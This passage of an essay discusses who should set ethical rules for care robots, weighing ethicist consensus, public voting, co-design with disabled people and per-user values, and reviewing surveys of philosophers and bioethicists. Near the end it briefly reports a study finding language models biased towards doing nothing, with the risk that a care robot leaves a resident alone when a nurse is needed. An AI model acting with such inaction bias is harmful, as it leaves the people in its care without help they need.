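Adjusting a robot's settings takes less work than writing new rules for every place. Ramanayake and Nallur cite an estimate that adapting one kind of driverless car to a new location would take nearly 200 rules and a national consultation. A robot could instead learn from the people around it, but Ramanayake and Nallur warn that nothing guarantees it would learn ethical behaviour. Their own robot's expert opinions came from one experienced elder-care practitioner. Adjusting the settings would change how readily the robot acted on those opinions, but they would still be that one practitioner's.

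Local learning also requires somebody to decide where one place ends and another begins. The Moral Machine's clusters would put a care home in Lyon with homes in Latin America, and one in Osaka with homes in Saudi Arabia. These groupings may describe how people play the game, but few people in Lyon would accept them as a reason to give their mother a robot that learned its norms in Colombia. Countries are more familiar groupings, but they contain just as much disagreement. One of Phutane and Vashistha's Indian participants said that a comment blaming disability on not being vegan was "a religious or caste-based issue as well". Many women called a question about someone's reproductive system insensitive and described their own experiences of polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal disorder. Language isn't a reliable boundary either, since Hindi speakers live in Leicester as well as Lucknow.

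Wherever the boundary falls, there will be minorities inside it. Suppose a home in Leicester sets its robot to suit most of its residents, who want their children kept out of their medical affairs. A widow from Lucknow who expects her son to hear everything will find the robot secretive. In a Lucknow home with the opposite setting, a widow who wants to keep a diagnosis from her son is worse off, because she can't take the information back once the robot has told him. Ramanayake and Nallur recognise that it can be wrong to impose a majority's values on a distinct group, which is one of their reasons for adapting robots. But adapting a robot to a town can also impose the majority's values on a smaller group within it.

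Disabled people face this problem almost everywhere, because they are usually a minority of the people around them. Ethicists could learn a separate principle from disabled people's cases, but the participants in India and the United States disagreed about what was insulting, and people with different impairments may disagree about much else. Principles for smaller groups would fit better, until each resident had her own. A personal principle might work well for how she likes to hear a reminder, but it wouldn't settle whether her son may know that she refused the pill. He could have his own principle, and the robot would need another rule to choose between them.

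## The case for letting the public, or those affected, set the rules

People who want the public or those affected to set the rules often start by questioning ethicists' authority. Even if ethicists around the world agreed about when a care robot should report a refused pill, and were right, a resident could still ask what entitles them to make rules for her home.

### What expertise doesn't settle

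In their paper on the Moral Machine, Awad and colleagues wrote that even if ethicists agreed on how driverless cars should handle moral dilemmas, the agreement would be useless if citizens rejected it and refused to use the cars. The same applies to a care robot that its users unplug. But a company could overcome such resistance by advertising, or avoid it by selling to care homes that give residents no choice. The residents would then have the robot without any say in its rules.

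Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, objects on principle. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), he argues that designers shouldn't try to find the true moral theory and program it into machines. He doubts that any existing theory is the whole truth. Even if one were, whoever discovered it couldn't expect to persuade everyone by evidence and argument, because people hold different but reasonable beliefs about what matters. Building AI to follow that theory would mean imposing it on people who reject it, which could become a form of domination if the technology were powerful enough.

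Gabriel looks instead for principles that people with different values could each accept. These can come from what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principle for their own reasons. For example, some people support human rights because they think life is sacred, and others because they see rights as a contract between citizen and state. Another method is Rawls's veil of ignorance, which the Andersons also invoke. Finally, Gabriel suggests voting and public debate. Their advantage is that people have actually endorsed the result, which he thinks makes it binding in a way that a good justification alone does not.

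The Andersons also rely on people agreeing for different reasons, but those people are ethicists. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) argues that principles for AI are legitimate only if people have a recognised right to speak about and influence them.

It is unclear how far this applies to a pill reminder. Gabriel concedes that the most widely accepted human rights, such as protection from violence, leave many situations undecided, and a patient skipping a diuretic is surely one of them. He also says that legitimacy may not be a concern for less powerful kinds of AI. A robot in one care home has little power over anyone outside it, but a manufacturer that puts the same rule into every home in a country has much more power.

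The Andersons could reply that if the robot doesn't follow the ethicists' rule, it will probably follow the manufacturer's, which no resident voted for either. People also accept rule by experts in other areas, such as the regulators who decide which drugs a pharmacy may sell. But those regulators act under laws that a parliament passed and can repeal. A parliament could give ethicists authority over care robots in the same way, and their authority would then come from the parliament, even if it chose them for their expertise.

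### Letting the public vote

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, asked how society could agree on ethical principles when even ethicists can't. They proposed that a machine could combine many people's opinions instead of following such principles. People compare pairs of outcomes, and from each person's choices a program learns how much weight that person gives to each feature of an outcome, such as the number of victims or their ages. The program then averages everyone's weights into a single model, which the machine uses to work out which outcome the voters would choose in a new dilemma.

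A person's score for an outcome is a weighted sum:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here x₁ is the amount of the first feature and w₁ is the person's weight for it. Someone who gives a weight of 3 to each child saved and 1 to each adult would rather save one child than two adults. If another voter gives 1 to each child and 3 to each adult, the averaged model gives 2 to both and chooses the option that saves more people. Noothigattu and colleagues built such a model from about 18 million comparisons by 1.3 million visitors to the Moral Machine website. They meant it only for cases where the car had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law didn't settle what to do.

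Combining people's opinions into one decision is difficult. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) traces the modern study of the problem to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved in 1951 that no method of turning individual rankings into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. Sometimes, whatever a care robot does, most voters would prefer that it do something else. Suppose a third of them rank its options as remind, notify, leave alone; another third as notify, leave alone, remind; and the rest as leave alone, remind, notify. Two thirds then prefer reminding to notifying, two thirds prefer notifying to leaving the person alone, and two thirds prefer leaving the person alone to reminding.

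Noothigattu and colleagues avoid having to choose between voting methods by proving that, for the kinds of model they use, the outcome with the highest score wins or ties for first place under all the common methods. But this works because the program has already merged the voters into one model, and the averaging removes much of the disagreement that can lead different methods to pick different winners.

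A survey is simpler, and researchers have used one to study the case of the refused pill. They told 223 people in the United States about Annie, a patient who refuses medicine that would prevent one of eight conditions, some mild and some severe. The participants then chose which of twelve robot actions were permissible. For about half of the combinations of action and condition, agreement was above 75%. The researchers concluded that the robot should always repeat its request and never restrain Annie, and that it should inform a doctor or somebody she trusts if the condition is severe.

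That result is useful, and getting it was much cheaper than convening ethicists. But the respondents disagreed about minor invasions of Annie's privacy when the condition was mild, which is the problem the diuretic and the coach trip raise. Their median age was 34, so few of them were likely to be living with such a robot soon.

LaCroix and Luccioni's objection to using the Moral Machine as a test of ethics applies to any poll, because people may prefer something wrong. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) imagines a culture that places less value on members of a racial minority. A car that followed this culture's votes would do the same. The objection is strongest against people who think a vote makes a rule right. Someone who claims only that the public should have authority can reply that a majority may be entitled to decide even when it decides badly, although most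 democracies protect some rights from the majority.

### How a vote can fail a minority

Suppose 16% of voters are disabled, which is the World Health Organization's estimate of their share of the world's population. A proposed rule would require care robots to report every refused pill, and 90% of disabled voters oppose it while 60% of other voters support it.

Disabled supporters contribute 1.6% of the total vote (10% of 16%) and other supporters contribute 50.4% (60% of 84%), so the rule passes with 52%. Even if every disabled voter had opposed it, it would have passed with 50.4%. A higher threshold helps, but perhaps not enough. A rule that every disabled voter opposed would still get 75.6% if 90% of the others supported it, which would count as strong agreement in the survey about Annie.

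These figures are invented, and disabled people seldom agree so closely. But no one in the example has to be prejudiced, since the other voters may be picturing a frail parent who forgets her insulin.

Averaging people's weights, as Noothigattu and colleagues do, gives a minority somewhat more influence. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, analysed a simplified population of two groups, each of which agrees within itself. They looked at the cases in which the groups disagree and calculated how often the averaged model sides with the smaller one. For a minority of 16%, their method gives these results:

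| How often the two groups agree | Share of disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|
| Two thirds of cases | 14% |
| Half of cases | 12% |
| A third of cases | 9% |
| A sixth of cases | 4% |

The minority always wins less than 16% of disputes, and its share shrinks as the groups grow further apart. If the groups instead voted on each dispute separately, the minority would lose every time.

The table also depends on people answering honestly. Feffer and colleagues show that the majority can exaggerate its views to cancel out the minority's, so that the average matches what the majority really wants. In their model, the majority wins every dispute whenever neither group can gain by changing its strategy.

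One alternative is to pick a voter at random for each decision and do what that voter wants. A group with 16% of the voters then wins about 16% of disputes, and nobody gains by lying about their preferences. But a lottery would then decide whether a robot reported a resident's pill. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tests voting rules meant to give groups influence in proportion to their size over a series of decisions, using models of different countries' Moral Machine players as the voters.

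Proportional influence suits decisions that affect everyone about equally. It suits care robots less well, because a disabled resident who gets her way in only 16% of decisions about her own pills hasn't been treated fairly. She could reasonably say that the public should have no vote on some of these decisions.

### Making the rules with disabled people

Designers can work with the people their robots will affect, rather than asking everyone. *Improving Inclusivity in Robotics Design* (De Saille, Kipnis and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes several ways of doing this. In participatory design, users contribute ideas but the designers make most of the decisions. In co-design, users share the decisions from the start, including what problem to solve.

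De Saille and colleagues held three online workshops in which a total of 20 physically disabled adults in Britain, aged 26 to 74, considered how a robot might improve their lives and what would make it useful. One group held an open philosophical discussion, one built models from Lego, and one used a standard industry method for developing products. Almost all the participants had conditions that began in adulthood and either fluctuate or get worse, and every group raised day-to-day changes in their abilities as a major concern. An ethicist judging single cases in GenEth could easily miss this, because whether a robot should leave a man to get up by himself may change from one day to the next.

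The researchers then gave a map of the themes to roboticists and designers. The team had not expected this to produce a workable design, but concluded that a similar series of workshops could produce results engineers can use. They left out people with cognitive or mental health conditions because they lacked the expertise to include them properly. Many people who use care robots have dementia, so later projects would need to include them.

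*Disability Rights and Robotics* describes a British project of 2019–20 that went further in sharing control. Its 25 co-researchers included disabled college students, carers, social work students and roboticists. They tried out Pepper, a humanoid robot, and Double, a screen on wheels that lets a person attend a meeting from elsewhere. The young disabled students said they had been scared or confused at first but felt happier once they met the robots. They suggested a robot could remind them to do things or help tidy their rooms. Other members worried about surveillance and wanted a right to refuse a robot.

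The group mainly demanded to be involved before anyone builds a prototype, because by then the designers have already chosen the options. It also produced key messages and questions for further research. But the pandemic moved the later work online, and the young students couldn't join the meetings to analyse the findings, so they received a draft to check instead.

Leaving people out can affect what researchers build. *Empowering or Excluding* (Silverman, Baguhn and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 646 studies of AI aids for blind and partially sighted people. Only 38 had involved such people in early design. Most of the studies were about handling objects or getting around, but a group of blind and partially sighted people said they most wanted help with reading text and detecting obstacles.

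Silverman and colleagues ran their own study for the American Foundation for the Blind, with 32 experts on AI and disability. Thirteen worked in private industry, nine for nonprofits, seven in universities and three for the federal government or a contractor. The researchers interviewed the experts and turned their opinions into statements, which the experts then rated on a seven-point scale in two rounds of questionnaires. In the second round, they could see the group's average ratings and one another's anonymous reasons, and could change their ratings. The researchers counted a statement as agreed if its ratings clustered closely together, with a standard deviation of 1 or less.

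The panel agreed that disabled people should take part at every stage of creating, buying and using systems that make decisions. It also agreed that businesses are accountable when AI they use makes biased decisions, but it did not agree that the AI's developers are. The American Foundation for the Blind then wrote principles, including that people should know how to appeal to a human reviewer. So the study changed the foundation's advice, but it doesn't report any change to an AI system.

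The method is probably the closest thing here to the Andersons' consensus, with experts on disability in place of ethicists. It has some of the same weaknesses. The breakdown of participants covers their jobs, gender, race and location but doesn't show how many were disabled. The measure of agreement shows only how close together the ratings were, so a statement with slight support from the panel could pass, as one about prenatal screening did.

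In *Disability data futures*, Newman-Griffis, Swenor and colleagues (2024) want more than consultation. Gillian Mason, a contributor, imagines disabled people leading the institutions that develop and regulate AI. She thinks that including disabled people only as users or patients treats them as passive recipients of support. Leading these institutions would give some disabled people real authority, but a blind executive would not necessarily know what an autistic teenager wants from a robot. The main difficulty with participation is that a few people always have to speak for many others. A majority vote at least gives a clear way to decide whose view wins.

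### A robot with its user's values

If nobody can speak for the resident, perhaps the robot should follow her own values. Misselhorn (2024), in *Machine Ethics in Care*, proposes a care robot that acts as its user's "moral avatar", a flexible extension of her moral character. The designers would give it a framework of values suited to care, and it would learn how she applies them. The framework draws on the capabilities approach of Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen, which measures how well a person's life is going by what she is actually able to do and be.

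Misselhorn contrasts this with earlier designs such as the Utilibot, a proposed robot that would assess its user's wellbeing from measurements such as pulse, blood pressure and temperature. Those might reveal a coming heart attack, but not how much she was looking forward to the coach trip. An avatar with that information could leave her alone when she skipped her diuretic, and another woman's avatar could tell her children if she wanted them to know, without either woman having to win a vote.

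Adam Poulsen makes a similar proposal in his paper with colleagues. He thinks good care depends on decisions that carer and patient make as they go along, so care robots should adapt to each user's values. For example, a robot that doesn't account for how much an old man values company may leave him isolated. But Poulsen would let robots adapt only in situations the designers have defined beforehand, and never where it could interfere with safety, as in a surgical robot.

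These limits are sensible, but they raise the original question again because someone other than the user has to set them. Even if a user has thought about it and wants the fourth glass of wine, her robot will follow her values only where they don't conflict with Poulsen's, which put wellbeing before pleasure.

A robot also affects people other than its user. Misselhorn suggests that a robot with one user can largely ignore the wellbeing of family and friends, because most of them can look after themselves. This is plausible in a private home, but in a shared home a resident might want her robot to record everyone who comes near her room, and her neighbour might object.

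### Who gets a say about who gets a say

All these procedures require somebody to decide whose values count. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that society has no single view for a machine to find, because the result depends on designers' prior decisions about whose views to include (standing), how to measure those views, and how to combine them.

Changing who can vote can reverse a result even if nobody changes their mind. In the vote on reporting refused pills, 16% of the voters were disabled and the rule passed with 52%. Suppose only people who use care robots could vote, and 80% of them were disabled. If support stayed at 10% among disabled voters and 60% among the others, the rule would fail with 20%. A company could therefore get either result by choosing who votes, without misreporting anyone's opinion. Relatives and nurses also have a claim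 to vote, since a missed dose may mean more work for them.

The designers can't avoid this decision by holding another vote, because they would first have to decide who could vote in it. Baum gives the example of women's suffrage, which in the United States and elsewhere began with men voting for it. The designers also can't leave the decision to the AI, since it would need initial instructions about whose views to consult.

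People who have a say in theory can also lose it because of how data are collected. Newman-Griffis and colleagues report that none of thirty nationally representative US federal surveys had procedures for making data collection accessible to disabled people. If a public vote on care robots used similar methods, some disabled people would be missing from the 16% before the votes were counted. Baum (2024) adds in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that people could deliberately manipulate society's values to bias the machines that follow them.

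Baum recognises that these problems affect other approaches too. If a machine's makers choose its rules in advance, the makers are the people with standing. On the Andersons' proposal, ethicists have standing, and somebody has to decide who counts as an ethicist. So Baum's argument gives no reason to prefer ethicists to residents. It does mean that a company can't avoid responsibility for a rule by saying the public chose it.

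He also notices a conflict between two common reasons for consulting the public, that people should have a say in decisions that affect them and that crowds make better decisions than individuals. Showing that a crowd's decisions are better requires a standard that doesn't come from the crowd. An ethicist might offer one, but people who want a say may not accept it.

### How developers of language models choose

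The companies behind language models have tried several of these procedures. Anthropic trains its model, Claude, on a document it calls a constitution, which *Claude's new constitution* describes as a crucial part of training that directly shapes Claude's behavior. According to *Claude's Constitution*, dated January 2026, Amanda Askell wrote most of the text, and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts and helped revise it. The company also sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, according to EAIWorld's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns*.

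Askell and Carlsmith, two philosophers at one company, wrote most of the rules, and outsiders commented on them. Ethicists therefore have a large role here, but it differs from the one the Andersons have in mind, because nobody needed to show that ethicists in general agreed with the rules.

OpenAI publishes a comparable document, the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports how the company had members of the public check these rules after it had written them. OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to judge model responses on contested subjects, and compared their views with the document. The participants mostly agreed with it, and OpenAI changed some passages where they didn't.

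Anthropic's earlier experiment gave the public more to do. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans, chosen to be broadly representative, to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The resulting constitution shared about half of its ideas with the one Anthropic had written. One of its new principles was to prefer responses that are understanding of disabled people and accessible to them. Anthropic later added a principle about respecting disability rights to the constitution for its 2024 Claude 3 models and credited this experiment as the source.

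So a mostly nondisabled public can produce a rule that helps disabled people, at least when the rule places little burden on others. It might be harder for that public to produce a helpful rule about whether a robot may report a disabled person to her family. Although the public proposed the principle, Anthropic decided whether to use it.

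## What ethicists' agreement is evidence of

Someone has to judge a care robot's rules, whoever proposes them. The Andersons treat agreement among ethicists as a sign that a rule is right. The strength of that evidence depends on how often ethicists judge correctly and whether they tend to make the same mistakes.

### When a majority is probably right

Suppose five judges face a question with two possible answers. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes have nothing to do with each other. The chance that at least three of them are right is:

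10(0.8)³(0.2)² + 5(0.8)⁴(0.2) + (0.8)⁵ ≈ 0.94

The majority is therefore right about 94% of the time, and with more judges the figure approaches 100%. The French mathematician Condorcet published this kind of reasoning in 1785. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five does worse and is right about 32% of the time.

Ethicists who learned from the same books probably share some mistakes. Suppose all five are wrong on 10% of the questions because they share a false assumption. To average 80% overall, each has to be right on about 89% of the remaining questions (80 out of 90). The majority answer is then right on nearly 99% of those, or about 89% of all the questions. Adding more ethicists who share the assumption barely helps, since even a thousand of them would all be wrong on the same 10% and couldn't pass 90%.

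The shared assumption reduces the reliability of unanimous verdicts even more. When the five judges' mistakes are unrelated, a unanimous verdict is wrong about once in a thousand times, but with the shared assumption it is wrong about once in six. A four-to-one vote would then be better evidence, because the dissenter shows that this isn't one of the questions on which everybody was misled. The example exaggerates, since real assumptions seldom mislead every member of a panel. But it still points to a problem for a method that selects cases on which ethicists agree, because those cases will include the ones they all get wrong for the same reason.

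A mixed group can be right more often than the ethicists even if each member is less reliable. Nine people who are each right only 70% of the time, but whose mistakes are unrelated, reach a correct majority about 90.1% of the time. That is slightly more often than any number of ethicists who share the assumption. Nine nurses from one care home wouldn't do as well, because they would share assumptions of their own and their mistakes would be related.

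All these percentages are invented. Nobody knows how often ethicists are right, because there is no independent way to check their answers. Researchers have instead looked for signs of unreliability, such as judgements that change when nothing relevant has changed.

### Order and wording

Much of this research uses the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In another version, the only way to save the five is to push a man into its path. Most people think pushing the man is worse than diverting the trolley.

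In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012), the order in which philosophers read such cases affected their judgements about as much as it affected other people's. The order also affected which principles the philosophers accepted. The doctrine of double effect holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them. Of the philosophers who read the diverting case first, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who read the pushing case first.

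The same researchers then tried to remove the effect. For *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015), they recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half the participants to think about arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. This didn't reduce the effect. Among professors who specialised in ethics, 26% gave the two trolley cases the same rating when the diverting case came first, and 56% did when it came second. The shift was smaller among the other philosophers, from 42% to 52%, though the difference between the groups may be due to chance.

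Wording mattered even more. Participants read about a disaster, such as a disease expected to kill 800 people, and chose between saving 200 for certain and a one-in-four chance of saving everyone. Among philosophers, 79% took the gamble when the options were described by the number of deaths, but 32% did when the same outcomes were described by the number of people saved. The figures for the other participants were 83% and 43%. Philosophers who called themselves experts on this effect were no less prone to it.

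One defence of the participants is that "200 people will be saved" could mean at least 200, which would make the different answers reasonable. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts would presumably know the numbers were meant to be exact. Their results surprised them, and they still suspect that some level of expertise protects people from these effects, though they haven't found it. The effect on principles is less certain, since the second study didn't reproduce the earlier result about double effect.

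The finding about wording matters for the medication principle that GenEth learned. Suppose a resident refuses a painkiller. One ethicist might describe this as leaving her in pain, which is a harm, and another as forgoing some relief, which is a lost benefit. The principle has the robot notify the overseer for a difference of 2 on harm but not for a difference of 2 on benefit. The two may really differ in some cases. But if ethicists are as easily swayed by wording as these philosophers were, whoever writes up the case could determine the verdict by how they word it, without anyone noticing.

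Changing the order of the cases moved the average rating for diverting the trolley by a full point on a seven-point scale, but the rating for pushing the man by only 0.3. Judgements were steadier about the act that people found clearly bad, which gives some support to the Andersons' plan to learn only from clear cases. Nobody seems to have run such a test on cases about refused pills. A panel could easily do so by reading its cases in random order, with half of its members seeing "harm" and half "lost benefit", and discarding any case where the order or wording changed the verdict.

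Tobia and two colleagues also found that philosophers, like other people, judged some acts differently depending on whether they imagined doing them or watching someone else do them. The effect was about as large in both groups but ran in opposite directions. The Andersons hope people will judge more fairly when they think about a robot rather than themselves. The Tobia study suggests that a change of viewpoint can change people's judgments, but not that the new judgments are better.

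Philosophers seem to be good at reasoning. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite studies in which philosophers did better than others on simple maths problems with tempting wrong answers, and in which philosophy graduate students were much better than schoolteachers at evaluating arguments and evidence. GenEth makes little use of this skill when ethicists give it verdicts, and more when it finds a contradiction they have to explain.

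### Whether ethicists behave better

If ethicists understood right and wrong better than other people, one might expect them to behave better. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, compared 198 ethics professors with 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They asked about eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, eating meat, replying to students' emails and keeping in touch with one's mother. For some of these, the researchers could also check what people had done.

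The ethicists held themselves to somewhat stricter standards on some issues. But Schwitzgebel (2011), announcing a draft in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, reported that they didn't behave significantly better than the two other groups on any of them. Compared with those groups, their conduct matched their stated views best on voting and worst on charitable giving.

This finding is weak evidence against the Andersons' proposal. A doctor who smokes can still be right about smoking, and a robot that follows an ethicist's principle won't break it out of tiredness or reluctance to part with money. The finding would count for more if Aristotle was right that moral understanding comes through practice, because we would then expect people who understand ethics better to behave better. The finding also weakens the suggestion that the public should trust ethicists because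 of their character.

### How far philosophers agree

Bourget and Chalmers's *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), the largest survey of philosophers' opinions, reports answers collected in 2020. Of the 7,685 philosophers invited, 1,785 completed the survey, and more than half of these worked in the United States. On ethical theory, 37% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, 32% deontology (which centres on duties) and 31% consequentialism (which judges acts by their results). Respondents could choose more than one theory.

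The Andersons never needed agreement about theory, only about cases. Here the philosophers agreed more, but not overwhelmingly:

| Question | Most common answer | Main rival answer |
|---|---|---|
| Divert the trolley? | Yes, 63% | No, 13% |
| Push the man? | No, 56% | Yes, 22% |
| Abortion in the first three months | Permissible, 82% | Impermissible, 13% |
| Capital punishment | Impermissible, 75% | Permissible, 18% |

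The rest gave other answers, such as that it depends or that they were undecided. Surprisingly, respondents agreed more about abortion, a standard example of a hopeless dispute, than about the trolley problem. The Andersons would probably set aside all four questions as too contested or too extreme for a care robot.

A bigger problem for them is that 34% of the survey's respondents favoured particularism, while 55% said that morality is a matter of general principles. Particularists doubt that any set of principles can capture what is right, since a feature that counts for an action in one case may count against it in another. They could agree with every verdict in GenEth and still object to the principle it extracts. So ethicists who agree on the cases may not agree on the principle the robot follows.

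Bourget and Chalmers think it unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth, so they don't offer their results as a guide to it. Their respondents are also the wrong group in one respect, since most weren't ethicists, let alone the applied ethicists whom Susan Anderson would ask.

### What bioethicists agree about

Pierson, Gibert and colleagues (2024), in *Bioethicists Today*, surveyed a group much closer to the one the Andersons have in mind. They contacted 1,713 people who had either presented at the main American bioethics conference in 2021 or 2022 or belonged to an American bioethics training programme. Of the 824 (48%) who replied, 87% thought abortion permissible and 59% thought clinicians may help patients end their lives on request. Only 15% thought it permissible to pay people for organs such as kidneys.

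Agreement was strongest that a clinician may not give life-saving treatment to an adult who is capable of deciding and has refused it, which is something the Andersons care about. *Comparing the results of two surveys on the views of bioethicists* (Räsänen, Nissinen and Louhiala, 2024) reports a similar result from a second survey: 95% of 200 researchers in the field agreed that patients should be allowed to refuse treatment that would benefit them.

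These surveys suggest the Andersons were right that ethicists would accept a patient's refusal of an antibiotic, a claim they had based on two philosophers' discussion. However, the agreement covers less than a care robot needs. No robot in the Andersons' work forces anyone to swallow a pill, but it is an open question whether a robot may tell somebody else about the refusal, and the surveys' statements about refusing treatment don't address that.

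The surveys also asked about disability. Nearly all the bioethicists in Pierson's survey said being unable to see is a disadvantage, but they disagreed about why. According to Räsänen and colleagues, 59% thought it would be a disadvantage even in a justly designed society, and 40% thought it was one only because society is unjustly designed. In their own survey, 26.5% agreed that disability is a mere difference and not a medical condition, while 61.5% disagreed. They conclude that more bioethicists accept the medical model of disability than the social model.

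That may be reading too much into two questions. Someone can think blindness would be a slight disadvantage in a just society and still believe that stairs, bad software and prejudice cause most of the harm. Even so, critics can't fairly say that all ethicists hold the medical view, since a large minority doesn't. The Andersons also can't appeal to a consensus on how much harm an impairment does, and that estimate affects the numbers that go into a robot's principle.

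### Who the bioethicists are

Pierson and colleagues found that bioethicists were more likely than the American public to accept abortion and less likely to accept paying organ donors. Pierson told the medical journalist Kusterbeck that bioethicists may have changed their minds by studying the issues, or that people who already held these views may have been more likely to enter the field. Only the first explanation would make their agreement a sign of expertise.

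The makeup of the field gives some reason to suspect the second. Nearly 80% of the survey's respondents were white, compared with 64% of American adults, according to a passage from the survey quoted by BioEdge (2025), a bioethics news site. The survey also found that 87% were liberal, according to *Is bioethics ok*, a podcast episode with Pierson, Gibert and two of their co-authors. Pierson thinks a field this uniform lacks some of the experience it needs to deal with complex questions, and that this also undermines its legitimacy.

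The religious makeup of a panel can affect how much its members agree. In Räsänen and colleagues' survey, 10% of atheists and 60.5% of theists disagreed that abortion is permissible. On a panel with equal numbers of each, about 35% would disagree, compared with 20.5% in the survey overall. The gap was wider on voluntary euthanasia, which 3.7% of atheists and 75% of theists opposed. These figures don't show which group is right. But if admitting different people to a profession would noticeably change its consensus, that consensus partly reflects who its members are.

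The agreement about refusing treatment looks more reliable. With 95% in favour, most of the theists must have agreed along with the atheists. Agreement between people who start from such different beliefs is better evidence than agreement among like-minded people, because they are less likely to share a mistake. They may still share one, because nearly all of them are highly educated people who are used to having their own refusals taken seriously.

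### A language model's advice beside an ethicist's

If ethicists have a skill that other people lack, their advice should stand out. *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, using questions that readers sent to The Ethicist, his New York Times column. Americans rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* adds that 900 people judged advice on 50 dilemmas, and that the two did about equally well on nuance.

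Because the public may not recognise good moral advice, *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) also included an expert panel of 13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi, of whom 17 responded. The study used dilemmas published after the release of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, so that it couldn't have seen Appiah's answers, and gave the model one of his replies as a guide to style. When the experts had to choose without knowing the source, they preferred GPT-4's answer 55.5% of the time, compared with 59.6% for laypeople. With so few experts, their preference could easily be due to chance, but they didn't clearly prefer the philosopher's answers.

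Style may explain part of the public's preference, as *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* argues about the earlier test in which American adults preferred GPT-4's moral evaluations to those of students. Good ratings also don't rule out bad judgement. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which language models were more biased than people towards doing nothing. One of the researchers warned that compelling advice isn't necessarily sound. A care robot with that bias might leave a resident alone when it should fetch a nurse.

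The comparisons with Appiah still make it harder to identify a moral expert from their advice. A patient can sometimes judge a surgeon by how other patients fared, but a resident has no comparable record of an ethicist's successes. To trust a panel, she needs some other reason to think its members judge well.

### Expert in what?

Philosophers have continued to argue about moral expertise since Singer defended it in 1972. David Archard's *Why Moral Philosophers Are Not and Should Not Be Moral Experts* (2011) denies that philosophers have a better command of morality than anyone else. He argues that philosophers build and test their theories using common-sense morality. If a theory implied that torturing people for fun was fine, they would reject it. Since everyone has a command of common-sense morality, he concludes that philosophers have no special source of knowledge.

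Archard seems right about the source, but it doesn't follow that everyone uses it equally well. Native speakers of English all know its grammar, but a good editor can still find mistakes in their sentences. Julia Driver, an American philosopher who defends moral expertise, compares it to expertise in language. In *Moral Expertise* (2013), she also distinguishes expertise in judging cases, acting well and analysing moral questions, and a person can have one without the others.

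Her distinction helps to sort the evidence. Schwitzgebel and Rust found no advantage for ethicists in acting well, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that philosophers' judgements of cases were no more stable than other people's. The evidence for an advantage in analysis is better. The finding about judgements doesn't rule out skill at judging cases among some applied ethicists. Someone who advises a hospital for twenty years hears from the families afterwards and can learn from this feedback, which imaginary trolley cases don't provide. But a philosophy degree doesn't guarantee this skill, so it has to be looked for in particular people.

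The German philosopher Bernward Gesang reached a similar position with a different argument. In *Are Moral Philosophers Moral Experts?* (2010), he defines moral experts as people whose moral judgements are very probably correct, and for the right reasons. He holds that a moral judgement is justified by how well it fits with a person's other judgements and principles. Philosophers are better at working out this fit. He calls them "semi-experts", which seems about right, because a coherent set of judgements can still start from a bad one.

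A weaker version of the Andersons' proposal withstands this objection. Ethicists would analyse cases, look for inconsistent verdicts and suggest which features explain them. Their verdicts would count as evidence, but agreement among five people wouldn't be enough to certify a principle. The panel would include people with different theories, religions and backgrounds, who would judge the cases separately before discussing them. The researchers would publish the dissenting votes. Nurses, residents and disabled people would supply cases and challenge the descriptions, because ethicists can't correct an assumption none of them has noticed.

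This would take more work than asking one ethicist to use GenEth, and it would settle fewer cases. The panel would probably agree that a capable adult has the right to refuse treatment. It might therefore agree that the man with the spinal cord injury may skip his muscle relaxant, but disagree about whether skipping it harms him.

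## Whether outsiders or disabled people judge disabled lives better

Disagreements like the one over the muscle relaxant also arise about how well a whole life is going. Disabled people often say their lives are going well when observers expect them to be going badly.

### Good lives where observers expect bad ones

Albrecht and Devlieger (1999) interviewed 153 disabled people for *The disability paradox*. Among those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent. Albrecht and Devlieger called this a paradox because most observers would think such lives undesirable.

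They explained it as a balance that people reach between body, mind and spirit. *A Matter of Taste*, a study of people with feeding tubes and ALS (a disease that gradually paralyses the muscles), rejects this explanation. When asked about their quality of life, people took their impairments as given and described the good things they still had. Constant pain, fatigue or being unable to communicate made life worse by interfering with those good things. If that is right, lost physical function doesn't reliably show how well somebody lives, and a doctor who uses it to estimate harm may be badly wrong.

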